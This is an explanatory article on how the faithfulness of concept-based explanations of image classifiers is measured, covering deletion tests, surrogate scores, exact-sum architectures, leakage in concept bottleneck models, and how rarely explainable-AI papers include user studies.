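# Faithfulness of concept-based explanations and the evidence from user studies in explainable AI

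## What is a concept-based explanation, and what would make one faithful?

A concept-based explanation accounts for a neural network's output using concepts that people already have words for, such as "wheel" or "striped". Such explanations have become the most common topic in explainable AI, the branch of machine learning that tries to make the behaviour of trained models understandable to people. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences of 2023 and 2024, and found that 31% concerned concept-based explanations.

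The usual test case is an image classifier, which takes the pixels of a photograph and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class it can recognise, such as "school bus", "zebra" or "shovel". A last step turns the logits into probabilities. The network computes the logits through a series of layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers produced by the previous layer and computes a new list, called its activations. Nobody assigns meanings to these activations. Training adjusts the network until the final scores are right, and the activations may come to represent any patterns that help produce those scores.

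A layer with 500 activations represents a photograph as a point in a 500-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed mixture of activations. From here on, a concept means a pattern inside a network that someone presents to people as one recognisable thing. The pattern is usually one such direction or a single unit. Usage varies, and *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a function that gives every input a number between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). It treats the pattern in the network as an estimator of this number, which makes it obvious that the estimate can be wrong.

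### Where and what

Before concept-based explanations, the standard explanation of an image classifier was a heat map, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the picture that a method credits for the output. *Grad-CAM* (2016) uses gradients to estimate how much each unit in the network's last convolutional layer matters to a chosen class, then combines the units' maps into one coarse overlay.

Such an overlay shows which pixels were important but not what about them mattered. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) give an example in *CRAFT*. ResNet50, a widely used classifier, labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". A heat map marked a region of the picture but did not explain the mistake. Their concept-based method attributed the decision mainly to two concepts, which they interpreted as "dirt" and "ski pants". People shovelling snow tend to wear ski pants, and the network's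 training images probably included no spacesuit trousers. This explanation is much more informative than the heat map, but it may not be true, since the concept names came from people looking at pictures that strongly activate the two concepts.

### The main families of method

One approach starts from a concept that a person has chosen. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method of this type, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). To test whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" output, an analyst collects photographs of striped things and random photographs, runs both sets through the network, and fits a flat boundary between their activations in one layer. The direction perpendicular to the boundary represents "striped". For each zebra photograph, the analyst then computes the directional derivative,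 which shows whether a tiny step in that direction would raise the zebra logit. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which it would. Even a random batch of pictures yields a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the fit, typically 500 times, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5. The score does not measure the size of the effect, so a score of 0.9 for stripes does not mean that stripes supply 90% of the logit. TCAV also provides information only about the concepts that the analyst thought to test.

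Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, removed that last restriction by searching a trained network for candidate concepts. Their algorithm, ACE, cuts images of one class into segments at three resolutions, groups the segments with similar activations, discards outliers and gives each group a TCAV score. For "police van", the tyres and the police logo scored as important. For basketball, the players' jerseys ranked above the ball, and the researchers found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training photographs they inspected. CRAFT, the method behind the astronaut example, replaces the grouping with matrix factorization. It writes the activations of image crops as a matrix A and approximates A as the product of two smaller matrices with no negative entries, A ≈ UWᵀ. Each column of W is a concept direction, and each row of U gives the amounts of the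 concepts in one crop. A crop can therefore be partly dirt and partly trousers, whereas ACE has to put each segment in a single group.

Sparse autoencoders do a similar job on a larger scale. A sparse autoencoder is a small added network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active concepts out of thousands, then rebuilds the activations from those few. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises having many concepts active at once. Researchers first developed the technique for language models and later applied it to vision. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways in which the resulting units can fail to match human concepts. "Striped belly" may split into one unit for stripes and another for bellies. A general unit may not activate on cases that a more specialised unit covers,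 and two things that usually occur together may merge into one unit. The paper concludes that accurate rebuilding does not guarantee a match with human concepts, so the match must be tested separately.

TCAV, ACE, CRAFT and most uses of sparse autoencoders yield post-hoc explanations, which are computed after a network has been trained. The alternative is to build the concepts into the network. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks that first predict named concepts from the image and then predict the answer from those concepts alone. For knee X-rays they used ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, to grade arthritis. For photographs of 200 bird species they used 112 attributes, such as wing colour. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct that one value and see how the grade changes.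 This approach requires people to annotate the training images with concepts. The best bottleneck model was modestly less accurate than a standard network on the birds, misclassifying 19.9% against 17.5%, and slightly more accurate on the knees.

Prototype networks need only class labels. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents ProtoPNet, a network that stores parts of training images (ten per class in the experiments) and compares every patch of a new image with each of them. The best match for each stored part becomes a similarity score, and each logit is a weighted sum of these scores. In one example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 against the stored head of a clay-coloured sparrow and 1.447 against that of a Brewer's sparrow. The arithmetic can be inspected, but it is less clear what the similarity consists of. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri,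 Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 papers on these networks, points out that a score does not show whether shape, colour or texture produced the match, and that the matching patches may look quite different to a person.

Bottleneck models and prototype networks are explainable by construction, meaning that they compute their output from the same concepts that the explanation shows. This does not guarantee that the explanation is faithful, as *ConceptSMILE* (2026) stresses for bottleneck models, because the concept scores can leak information about the class. For example, if the score for "wing colour" also contains information about the species, the second stage can use that information, and the explanation will attribute its effect to wing colour.

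### Splitting a logit into contributions

Many of these methods produce a list of concept contributions, each the part of a logit that the method attributes to one concept. In the simplest case, the logit is a weighted sum of concept activations plus a constant, and a concept's contribution is its activation times its weight. The contribution can also be computed as the drop in the logit when the concept is set to zero, or the rise when the concept is inserted alone. Kůr and colleagues prove that in this case these calculations agree, and the contributions plus the constant add up exactly to the logit. When the rest of the network is not a simple sum, the calculations can disagree and their totals can differ from the logit.

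When concepts are discovered in a finished network, their contributions add up to the logit that the network would give if it ran on the rebuilt activations, which may differ from the logit it actually gave. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this gap by placing a sparse autoencoder inside the network, so that every logit is computed from the rebuilt activations. It combines the autoencoder with B-cos layers, whose output is always an exact weighted sum of their input, with weights that depend on the input. In the paper's illustration, a "yellow" concept contributes 4.3% of the logit for "school bus".

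### One school bus, two explanations

A simpler version of the school bus example, with invented figures, helps distinguish three properties that are easy to confuse. Suppose a network gives a photograph a "school bus" logit of 4.0, and this logit really is the sum of the figures in the middle column. The right-hand column shows a rival explanation that swaps two of those figures.

| Concept | What the network computes | Rival explanation |
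|---|---|---|
| wheel | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| yellow | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| road | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| total | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Both columns name the same concepts and add up to the right logit, but the rival explanation is false. If anything, it looks better, since yellow is what most people would mention first about an American school bus. If removing a concept removes its contribution and changes nothing else, painting the bus grey lowers the logit to 2.5 and hiding the wheels of the yellow bus lowers it to 2.0, whereas the rival explanation implies the reverse.

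Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the network computes (papers also use "correctness" or "fidelity"). Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to people, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued for keeping the two strictly apart. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge. They also argued that even models supposedly interpretable by design need to be tested for faithfulness.

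Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies and will be wrong somewhere. This seems right, since a third account of the bus, with 1.9 for wheel and 1.6 for yellow, would be slightly wrong but would still correctly predict that hiding the wheels does more damage than repainting the bus. How to measure the degree remains unsettled. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because different measures rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models.

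Understanding is what a person can do after seeing explanations, such as predict the network's output or name the rule it follows. *Interpreto* (2025), which presents a software library for explaining language models, breaks this into two steps. The person has to predict from the input which concepts will be active, and then predict the output from those concepts. Either step can fail even when the explanation is perfectly faithful. For example, if the direction labelled "wheel" also responds to round headlamps, someone who trusts the label will overestimate how far the logit drops when the wheels are removed.

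### Testing with people and without

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) divides evaluations of explanations into three kinds, a scheme the field still uses. Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing their real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. It is the most direct test and the most expensive. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but simplifies the task so that lay participants can take part. An experimenter might show participants pairs of explanations and ask which is better, or use forward simulation, in which participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Functionally-grounded evaluation (functional evaluation from here on) involves no participants and computes a score as a stand-in for quality, such as how few concepts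 an explanation uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it suitable when earlier experiments with people have shown that the score is a good stand-in.

Suppose volunteers see explanations like the one for the bus, predict whether the network will label new photographs "school bus", and get 80% right. Without a comparison, that figure means very little, because anyone who knows what a school bus looks like would do well with no explanation. A controlled user study therefore compares people who get the explanation with people who get none, or a different one, and keeps the photographs and questions the same for everyone. Random assignment guards against the chance that one group was already better at the task. Some studies also give one group a placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but carries no information about the model. If the placebo group does equally well, the content of the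 real explanation was not what helped.

### From network to explanation, from explanation to person

A concept-based explanation gives someone a correct picture of a network only if two conditions hold. First, the figures for wheel, yellow and road must match what the network computed. Researchers check this mostly by computation, for example by deleting a concept and measuring the change in the logit. Second, the person must take "wheel" to mean what the network responds to and draw the right conclusions from the 2.0. Checking this requires a user study, and few papers include one.

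Making concepts easier to understand can make the account of what they contribute less accurate, and vice versa. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues observed in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025) that methods for discovering concepts often favor one over the other. ACE produces image segments that people find easy to name, but it has to rescale each segment and fill in its surroundings before the network can process it, which distorts the activations it is meant to explain. A later method, multi-dimensional concept discovery, splits the logit into contributions that sum exactly to it, but its developers did not measure whether people could understand the concepts.

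## How can faithfulness be measured without human participants?

Most tests of faithfulness involve no human participants. Jacovi and Goldberg give the standard argument for leaving people out, which is that faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and a model. If someone reads that wheels and yellow paint produced the label "school bus" and finds this sensible, they have compared the explanation with their own idea of a bus, which measures plausibility. To judge faithfulness, they would already have to know how the network works, and then they would not need the explanation.

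For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg reject tests that compare explanations with human annotations of the right evidence. Suppose annotators mark the wheels and windows as the reasons for calling something a school bus. An explanation that correctly shows that a network relies on the road would score lower, because the annotators described buses rather than the network.

Better performance by users doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. These heat maps don't show how the model reached its answers, but users find the highlighted words more convincing than the highlighted punctuation, so they accept more of the right answers and do better at their task.

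The argument rules out asking people to judge explanations, but not every use of people. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves mention forward simulation, in which a person uses an explanation to make predictions and a researcher compares them with the model's. The person doesn't judge the explanation, but the result still depends on their skill as well as on the explanation.

Testing faithfulness without people requires an assumption about how a model's reasoning affects its outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg found three such assumptions in the literature. The first is that models with the same outputs reason in the same way, so if an explanation can be used to make predictions, they should match the model's. The second is that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs, so a small change to the input should not greatly change the explanation. The third is that parts of the input contribute independently,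 so erasing an important part should change the output and erasing an unimportant part should not. Each assumption can fail. For example, two networks can produce the same outputs through different reasoning, and wheels may affect a model's output more when a vehicle is yellow than when it is grey. Tests based on these assumptions are therefore better at showing that an explanation is unfaithful than at confirming that it is faithful.

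### Deleting concepts

Deletion tests apply the independence assumption to concepts. The tester removes concepts one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and records the logit after each removal. In the invented school bus example, the network's logit of 4.0 consists of 2.0 for wheel, 1.5 for yellow and 0.5 for road, and the rival explanation swaps the figures for wheel and yellow. The tester therefore deletes the wheels first when testing the faithful explanation and the yellow first when testing the rival.

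| Concepts deleted | Logit, in the faithful explanation's order | Logit, in the rival's order |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| one | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| two | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| three | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The usual score is the area under the falling line, and lower is better. Here it is 4.5 for the faithful explanation and 5.0 for the rival, so the faithful one correctly ranks first. But the score depends only on the order of the concepts. An explanation with 3.9 for wheel, 0.06 for yellow and 0.04 for road would also score 4.5, although it implies that repainting the bus would hardly matter.

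*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, CVPR 2026) rejects deletion tests for more basic reasons, the first being that it is unclear how to delete a concept. ACE's deletion test paints the relevant pixels grey, while CRAFT's sets the concept's activation to zero. Other tests fill the gap with invented background, mask the region so that the network skips it, or set some of the network's weights to zero. A valid deletion would remove the concept completely and leave every other concept alone, but nothing guarantees that any of these methods does so. For example, grey paint over the wheels of a bus also covers some road. An earlier version of the work, *Towards Spatially-Aware and Optimally Faithful Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar, Dalal and Ahuja, 2025), found that deletion scores change with the method of deletion.

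Kumar and Ahuja also object that deletion creates unnatural inputs. A network learns from ordinary photographs, and a bus with grey holes for wheels resembles none of them. The network's output on such a picture may have little to do with how it handles real buses. They cite an attack on methods that explain models by perturbing their inputs. The attackers changed a model's behaviour only on unrealistic inputs, which hid its reliance on features it should not have used. Kumar and colleagues concede that this is less of a problem when the concepts come from the last layer before the output, since the logits are a linear function of the activations there.

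### Rebuilding the output from the explanation

As an alternative, Kumar and Ahuja favour a surrogate test. A surrogate is a function that predicts the network's output from the explanation alone. If φ(x) is the network's output for input x, E(x) the explanation and s the surrogate, the error on that input is d(φ(x), s(E(x))) for some distance d. The average error over many inputs measures how unfaithful the explanations are.

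Telling a good explanation from a bad one requires more than one input. The faithful and the rival figures for the school bus add up to the same total, so a surrogate test can distinguish them only on other pictures, such as one of a grey bus.

The value of such a test depends on its surrogate. Two earlier concept-discovery methods, ICE and ConceptSHAP, had their own surrogate tests. ICE's test rebuilds the layer's activations from the concepts and runs the network's own final layer on the result. ConceptSHAP's test trains a small extra network, with about a million parameters, to do the rebuilding. Kumar and Ahuja argue that a surrogate should represent the mental arithmetic a reader must do to get from the explanation to the prediction. No reader can carry out a million-parameter calculation, so a good score from such a surrogate is weak evidence of what a reader can learn from the explanation.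 Both tests also ignore the importance figures shown in the explanation, and both measure errors on a single class.

Their own measure, SURF (surrogate faithfulness), uses the simplest surrogate available. For class i it computes

ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ pᵢₖ

where pᵢₖ is the amount of concept k that the method finds in the image and αᵢₖ is the importance that it gives the concept for class i. The surrogate has nothing to learn. SURF then compares the result with the network's output in two ways. One is the average absolute error in the logits over all classes. The other is half the sum of the absolute errors in the class probabilities, which runs from 0 to 1 and amounts to the share of probability that the surrogate puts on the wrong classes. Each covers a weakness of the other, since averaging over all the logits dilutes the predicted class, while probabilities are dominated by it.

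Measures of faithfulness are hard to test because nobody knows the right answers, so Kumar and Ahuja built three explanations whose ranking was known in advance. They used the network's own final layer as the perfect explanation, with each class's weight vector as a concept and the vector's length as its importance. For a worse explanation, they replaced the importances with random numbers, and for the worst, they made the concepts random too. Any sound measure should give the three explanations progressively worse scores.

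ICE's test gave full marks to both the perfect explanation and the one with random importances. ConceptSHAP's test did worse. In one of its two variants, the surrogate agreed with the network's top class on 9% of images with the perfect explanation and on almost 98% with random concepts. The trained part of the surrogate had evidently learned to reproduce the network's predictions itself. SURF's probability error was 0 for the perfect explanation, 0.862 with random importances and 0.883 with random concepts. Even with random importances, SURF's surrogate matched the network's top class 97.5% of the time, so matching the top class is weak evidence of faithfulness.

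Kumar and Ahuja then scored seven existing methods, with five concepts per class, on a ResNet-50 that classifies photographs of objects.

| Method | Same top class as the network | Average logit error | Probability error (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 1.04 | 0.195 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 1.97 | 0.384 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 2.60 | 0.426 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 3.33 | 0.628 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 3.19 | 0.878 |
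| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 3.28 | 0.882 |
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 3.40 | 0.932 |

MCD is multi-dimensional concept discovery, HU-MCD is the later version by Grobrügge and colleagues, and CDISCO finds its concepts with a singular value decomposition. Even the best method misplaced about a fifth of the probability. On a second task, estimating a person's age from a photograph, the sparse autoencoder's surrogate differed from the network's estimate by 3.67 years on average, and CDISCO's differed by 32.6 years. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful.

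That verdict is a little harsh on some of the methods. CRAFT looks for concepts within the images of one class, to explain that class. SURF tests whether CRAFT's "school bus" concepts also account for the low "school bus" logit of a zebra, and Kumar and Ahuja name this mismatch as a main cause of the large errors. CRAFT's importances are also sensitivity scores, not designed as weights in a sum. In SURF's defence, a reader who sees a list of concepts with a number beside each will probably treat the numbers as shares of the output, whatever the developers meant by them. A bad score shows that the explanation fails as a sum, which is a narrower fault than naming the wrong concepts.

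Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily as the number of concepts grew, and both levelled off. Grobrügge and colleagues had used a deletion test to argue that HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD. By SURF's measure, HU-MCD is more faithful only when both methods use few concepts, and MCD overtakes it as the number grows.

SURF's main limitation is that it works only on the final layer, where a weighted sum is the right form for the surrogate. In earlier layers, the path to the output is non-linear, and Kumar and Ahuja leave that case to future work. Deletion can be applied at any layer, but unnatural activations cause the most problems in earlier ones. A perfect SURF score is also easy to get without an understandable explanation, since the network's own weights achieve one and people can't interpret them.

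### Making the contributions add up

FaCT, the network that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, needs no surrogate because the network itself computes the sum of the contributions. Ordinary layers do not allow this, because each unit adds a constant called a bias to its weighted inputs before replacing a negative result with zero. The bias belongs to none of the inputs, so their contributions cannot add up to the output.

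A B-cos unit has no bias. It scales its weight vector to length 1, takes the weighted sum of its inputs, and multiplies this by a power of the cosine of the angle between the weights and the input:

output = (ŵ · x) × |cos(ŵ, x)|^(B−1)

With B = 2, weights of 0.6 and 0.8, and inputs of 7 and 1, the weighted sum is 4.2 + 0.8 = 5.0. The weight and input vectors are 45 degrees apart, so the unit multiplies this sum by the cosine, about 0.71, to give an output of 3.54. Because the cosine multiplies both terms, the output splits exactly into 2.97 from the first input and 0.57 from the second. For this input, the unit acts like a plain weighted sum with weights of about 0.42 and 0.57. A different input can give different weights, which is why Parchami-Araghi and colleagues call the layer dynamic-linear.

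A layer of such units outputs W̃(x)x, its input x multiplied by a matrix that depends on x. The next layer multiplies the result by another matrix, and the product of the two matrices is also a matrix. A stack of B-cos layers of any depth therefore has the same form, W̃(x)x, and each of its outputs is an exact weighted sum of the original inputs.

FaCT inserts a sparse autoencoder into this stack. If F stands for the activations at the chosen layer, the encoder computes concept activations U = ReLU(EF), where E is a matrix and ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros. The decoder then rebuilds the layer as F̆ = DU. A standard autoencoder has biases as well, and FaCT's has none, because a bias would again leave a remainder that belongs to no concept. ReLU causes no trouble, since it only multiplies each number by 1 or 0. The remaining B-cos layers receive F̆ in place of F. Everything after the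 concepts is then dynamic-linear, so the logit of class c is

L_c = Σₖ M_cₖ(U) Uₖ

where M(U) is the matrix that the later layers and the decoder produce for this image. Each term is the contribution of one concept, and the terms add up to the logit with nothing left over. (In an image network each concept has an activation at every position in the picture, and its contribution is the total over positions.) The same reasoning applied to the layers before the autoencoder splits each concept's activation into exact contributions from pixels, which gives a heat map for the concept that involves no approximation.

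The autoencoders have 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, and in most versions no more than 32 are active at any one position. All classes share the same concepts, which helps explain misclassifications. When FaCT labelled a basketball photograph "volleyball", the contributions showed that concepts for a ball, jerseys and limbs had raised the logits for both sports.

FaCT is nearly as accurate as the same B-cos networks without an autoencoder. On ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, its accuracy was less than three percentage points lower across three architectures and several layers.

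Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also ran a deletion test on 400 ImageNet photographs. They removed concepts in the order of FaCT's contributions, then in the orders given by two common importance measures, one based on gradients and the other on Sobol indices, the sensitivity scores that CRAFT uses. The logit and the accuracy fell fastest with FaCT's order, most clearly in early layers. The comparison put the Sobol indices at some disadvantage, because estimating them for thousands of concepts takes so much computation that the researchers could run only 4 sampling rounds, where CRAFT uses 32. Even 4 rounds took over 32,000 runs of the network per image.

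In the early layers, accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions because of a handful of concepts that were active in every photograph. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that these "always-on" concepts store the layer's average activation, which the autoencoder needs for reconstruction and cannot store in a bias. If so, these concepts reintroduce the constant that the design excludes. When they repeated the test without deleting these concepts, accuracy no longer collapsed and FaCT's order still did best. But part of every logit in those layers is still attributed to the always-on concepts, from which a reader learns nothing about the particular photograph.

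### What an exact sum leaves open

FaCT's contributions are exact for the network that contains the autoencoder, but not for the original B-cos network, whose weights the researchers left unchanged and whose activations the autoencoder only approximates. Similar accuracy does not show that the two networks behave alike, because two networks can be right equally often and still disagree about many photographs. This does not matter to someone who deploys FaCT itself, but for someone who wants to understand the original network, FaCT is a post-hoc explanation.

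A more serious problem is that an input's contribution can differ from its causal effect. In the example with inputs of 7 and 1, the second input contributes 0.57 to an output of 3.54. Setting it to zero also changes the angle, so the output falls to 4.2 × 0.6 = 2.52 rather than 2.97. That loss of 1.02 is nearly twice the contribution. In a simple weighted sum the loss would equal the contribution, but here the weights depend on every input. So "yellow contributes 4.3% of the logit" is true as accounting, but it does not measure how far the logit would fall without the yellow. FaCT's deletion results support its ranking of concepts, but the sizes of the contributions remain untested.

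Other sets of concepts are also possible. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues trained autoencoders on the same layer with different limits on how many concepts could be active, and compared the resulting sets with a stability score. The score was 0.76 for an early layer and 0.70 for a late one, so much of each set recurred but not all of it. Each set gives an exact sum for its own version of the network.

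### Information that leaks through a bottleneck

In a concept bottleneck model, people specify the concepts, and the final prediction depends only on the concept scores. This guarantee looks even stronger than FaCT's, as long as the scores don't leak other information. Whether they do depends largely on how the model is trained. Koh and colleagues described three training procedures. In independent training, one part learns to predict the concepts from the image, and the other learns to predict the answer from the true concepts. In sequential training, the second part learns from the first part's predictions instead. In joint training, both parts learn together, so the concept scores can change in ways that help predict the answer.

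Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested this by training models to grade arthritis in knee X-rays through a single concept. They compared these models with an "oracle" that received the concept's true value. For one of the ten concepts, the error was 0.80 for the oracle, 0.79 for the independently trained model and 0.44 for the jointly trained model. With all ten concepts, the joint model's error was only slightly lower, at 0.42. The true value of one concept does not carry enough information about the grade to explain an error of 0.44, so the joint model must have passed other information through the bottleneck.

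Extra information can leak through a concept's numerical value. A bone spur is either present or absent, but the network outputs a number such as 0.71 or 0.74, and the second part of the network can learn to use the difference. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a model encodes the name of a basketball team in its "young" concept and uses it to predict that a person is male. Such leakage is hard to notice because the concept can still be accurate by the usual measure.

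Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define leakage using mutual information, the amount of information one quantity gives about another. A concept leaks if its predicted value gives more information about the answer, or about another concept, than its true value does. They describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy images, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts, so the model may learn to encode it in the tumour grade. A doctor who then corrects a wrong tumour grade also changes the encoded information about spread, and the recommendation may shift for reasons unrelated to the grade.

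*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) shows how much accuracy can depend on leaked information. It adds a penalty that pushes each concept's internal value to contain only that concept. One task was to name the shape in a computer-generated scene, with the colours of the floor and walls deliberately left out of the list of concepts. A standard bottleneck model was 100% accurate, but its internal values removed 18% of the uncertainty about those colours that remained once the listed concepts were known. The model also kept information about the scene's orientation, which was of no use for the task. The strongest penalty reduced the 18% to zero and accuracy to 30%. On bird photographs, with about half of the attribute groups withheld, accuracy fell only from 77.6% to 73.5%. On some datasets, correcting many of the standard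 model's concepts by hand made its predictions worse.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against trying to remove all leakage, because real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. A model that has to identify reptiles without a concept for scales must get that information some other way or fail. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when the model stays accurate and still improves as people correct its concepts, and proposes encouraging this by training the model to do well when all its concepts have been corrected. This is a reasonable defence of such models as tools, but it does not make their explanations faithful. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that a user who sees only the concept scores cannot fully reconstruct how the model reached its answer, but replies that a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions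 either when concepts are missing. That reply seems less convincing, because a model without leakage does at least compute its answer, good or bad, from the concepts it shows.

A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed Parisini and colleagues' measures for four architectures, including an energy-based model that scored 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for a standard bottleneck model. The energy-based model leaks almost nothing through its concepts because it predicts the label from the image and does not rely on them.

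The surest remedy is what Parisini and colleagues call a hard bottleneck, which trains the two parts independently and rounds every concept to 0 or 1 before passing it on. The rounding removes any extra information carried in the decimals, but it often lowers accuracy. It also does not ensure that the model finds a concept in the right place. Margeloiu and colleagues drew heat maps for the concept "wing pattern" and found that they covered the whole bird, for both the independently trained model and the joint one. They add that the heat-map methods may partly explain this result.

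### Erasing sets of concepts

If sums do not establish causes, one can test for them by intervening. A deletion test does this by removing concepts in one fixed order. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, search for two kinds of concept set. A set is sufficient if the network keeps its prediction when every concept outside the set is erased. A set is contrastive if erasing only the concepts in it changes the prediction. They look for minimal sets of each kind, which no longer meet the definition if any concept is taken out.

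The school bus example shows why concepts should be tested in sets. Suppose the runner-up class is "truck", with a logit fixed at 1.8. Erasing the wheels leaves "school bus" at 2.0, erasing the yellow leaves 2.5 and erasing the road leaves 3.5. The label stays the same each time, so testing only single concepts would suggest that none of them is necessary. But erasing wheel and yellow together leaves 0.5, and erasing wheel and road leaves 1.5, so either pair of erasures changes the label to "truck". The minimal sufficient sets are wheel alone and yellow with road, each of which gives 2.0. The rival explanation from the deletion test implies that yellow alone is sufficient, but yellow alone gives 1.5 in the network, so this test detects the error.

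Canizales and colleagues took their concepts from CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in the same space. For example, they averaged the representations of several captions about harbours to get a "harbour" direction, then used a linear map to translate it into the activations of the network under study. They tried three ways of erasing a concept. The first removes the activations' components along the erased directions and keeps their components along the others unchanged. The second rewrites the activations as a sum of a few concepts and leaves out the erased ones. The third transforms the activations so that no linear classifier can detect the concept.

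Vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts have too many combinations to check them all. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the network away from its original prediction, so each check takes only one run of the network. They report evidence for this assumption in their models, but it would fail wherever a concept counts against the predicted class, as snow might count against "school bus" in a network trained on summer photographs.

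The search found hundreds or even thousands of minimal sets for many images, but ten or fewer sets were enough to cover all the images in most of the groups studied, such as correctly classified deer. No erasure method was consistently the best.

Canizales and colleagues note that erasing one concept may still alter the strength of others in practice. With VGG19, one of their networks, the method that rewrites activations as a few concepts often changed the prediction before erasing anything, so they had to drop it. The results are therefore causal evidence of how the network responds to a particular kind of edit. How well they carry over to a photograph that lacks the concept depends on the quality of the edit.

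### The names of the concepts

Some of the sets were odd. For example, when CLIP was the classifier, one of the most widely applicable explanations for images of ships combined boat, sea and wreck with sausage. CLIP may use something sausage-like to recognise ships, or the direction computed from captions about sausages may also respond to long, rounded shapes, which would make "sausage" a poor name for it. Erasing the direction has the same effect in both cases, so it can't distinguish between them.

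None of the tests described so far checks whether a concept's label is correct. If someone swapped the labels "wheel" and "yellow" on the two directions in the bus network but left each direction's numbers unchanged, the reader would be misled about the network, yet the deletion curve, the SURF score and the sufficient sets would all stay the same. FaCT's exact sum doesn't check labels either, which is why Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also had volunteers rate its concepts and devised a score for how consistent the concepts are. When they used an automatic tool to name the concepts behind the volleyball mistake, it called one of them "flexible", though the researchers had called it "limbs" after looking at the same pictures.

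## How many explainable AI papers test explanations on people, and how well?

Testing whether people understand a concept's label as intended requires participants, and most papers on explainable AI have none. Estimates of the share with participants range from under 1% to about 20%. They vary so widely mainly because the reviewers counted different sets of papers.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, give the lowest figure. They spent three months with a professional librarian designing a search of Scopus, a database of academic publications. The search returned 18,254 papers from the past decade with a phrase such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning" in the title or abstract. Of these, 253 also contained a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback". Three people scored each of the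 253, excluded 16 as off topic, such as surveys of the field and philosophical arguments, and found some form of human study in 128 of the other 237.

Of the papers that appeared to include a human evaluation, 128 (54%) did. That is 0.7% of all 18,254 papers. Suh had expected 30% or 40%, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works.

### Why 0.7% is too low

Suh and colleagues read only the 253 papers, so the 0.7% is a lower bound, as some of the other 18,001 papers may also contain human studies. The team also writes that among papers that do not mention people, fewer than 8 in 1,000 provide evidence from a human evaluation. Their data cannot support this, since they read none of those papers.

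Some of the unread papers probably contain a user study. A paper on a new method may cover its study in half a page near the end and leave it out of the abstract. The search can also miss a study that the abstract mentions, because the printed search string requires "human" or "user" just before a form of "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluate", "validate", "feedback" or "interview". "Study" is not on the list, so the sentence "we ran a user study with 200 participants" would not match.

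Other reviews found more user studies than Suh and colleagues did. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, searched Scopus and two other databases with terms that included "user study". They found 220 papers in which people assessed AI explanations, although their search ended in July 2022. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, collected 607. If all 607 were among the 18,254 papers, the share with user studies would be 3.3%, nearly five times the published figure.

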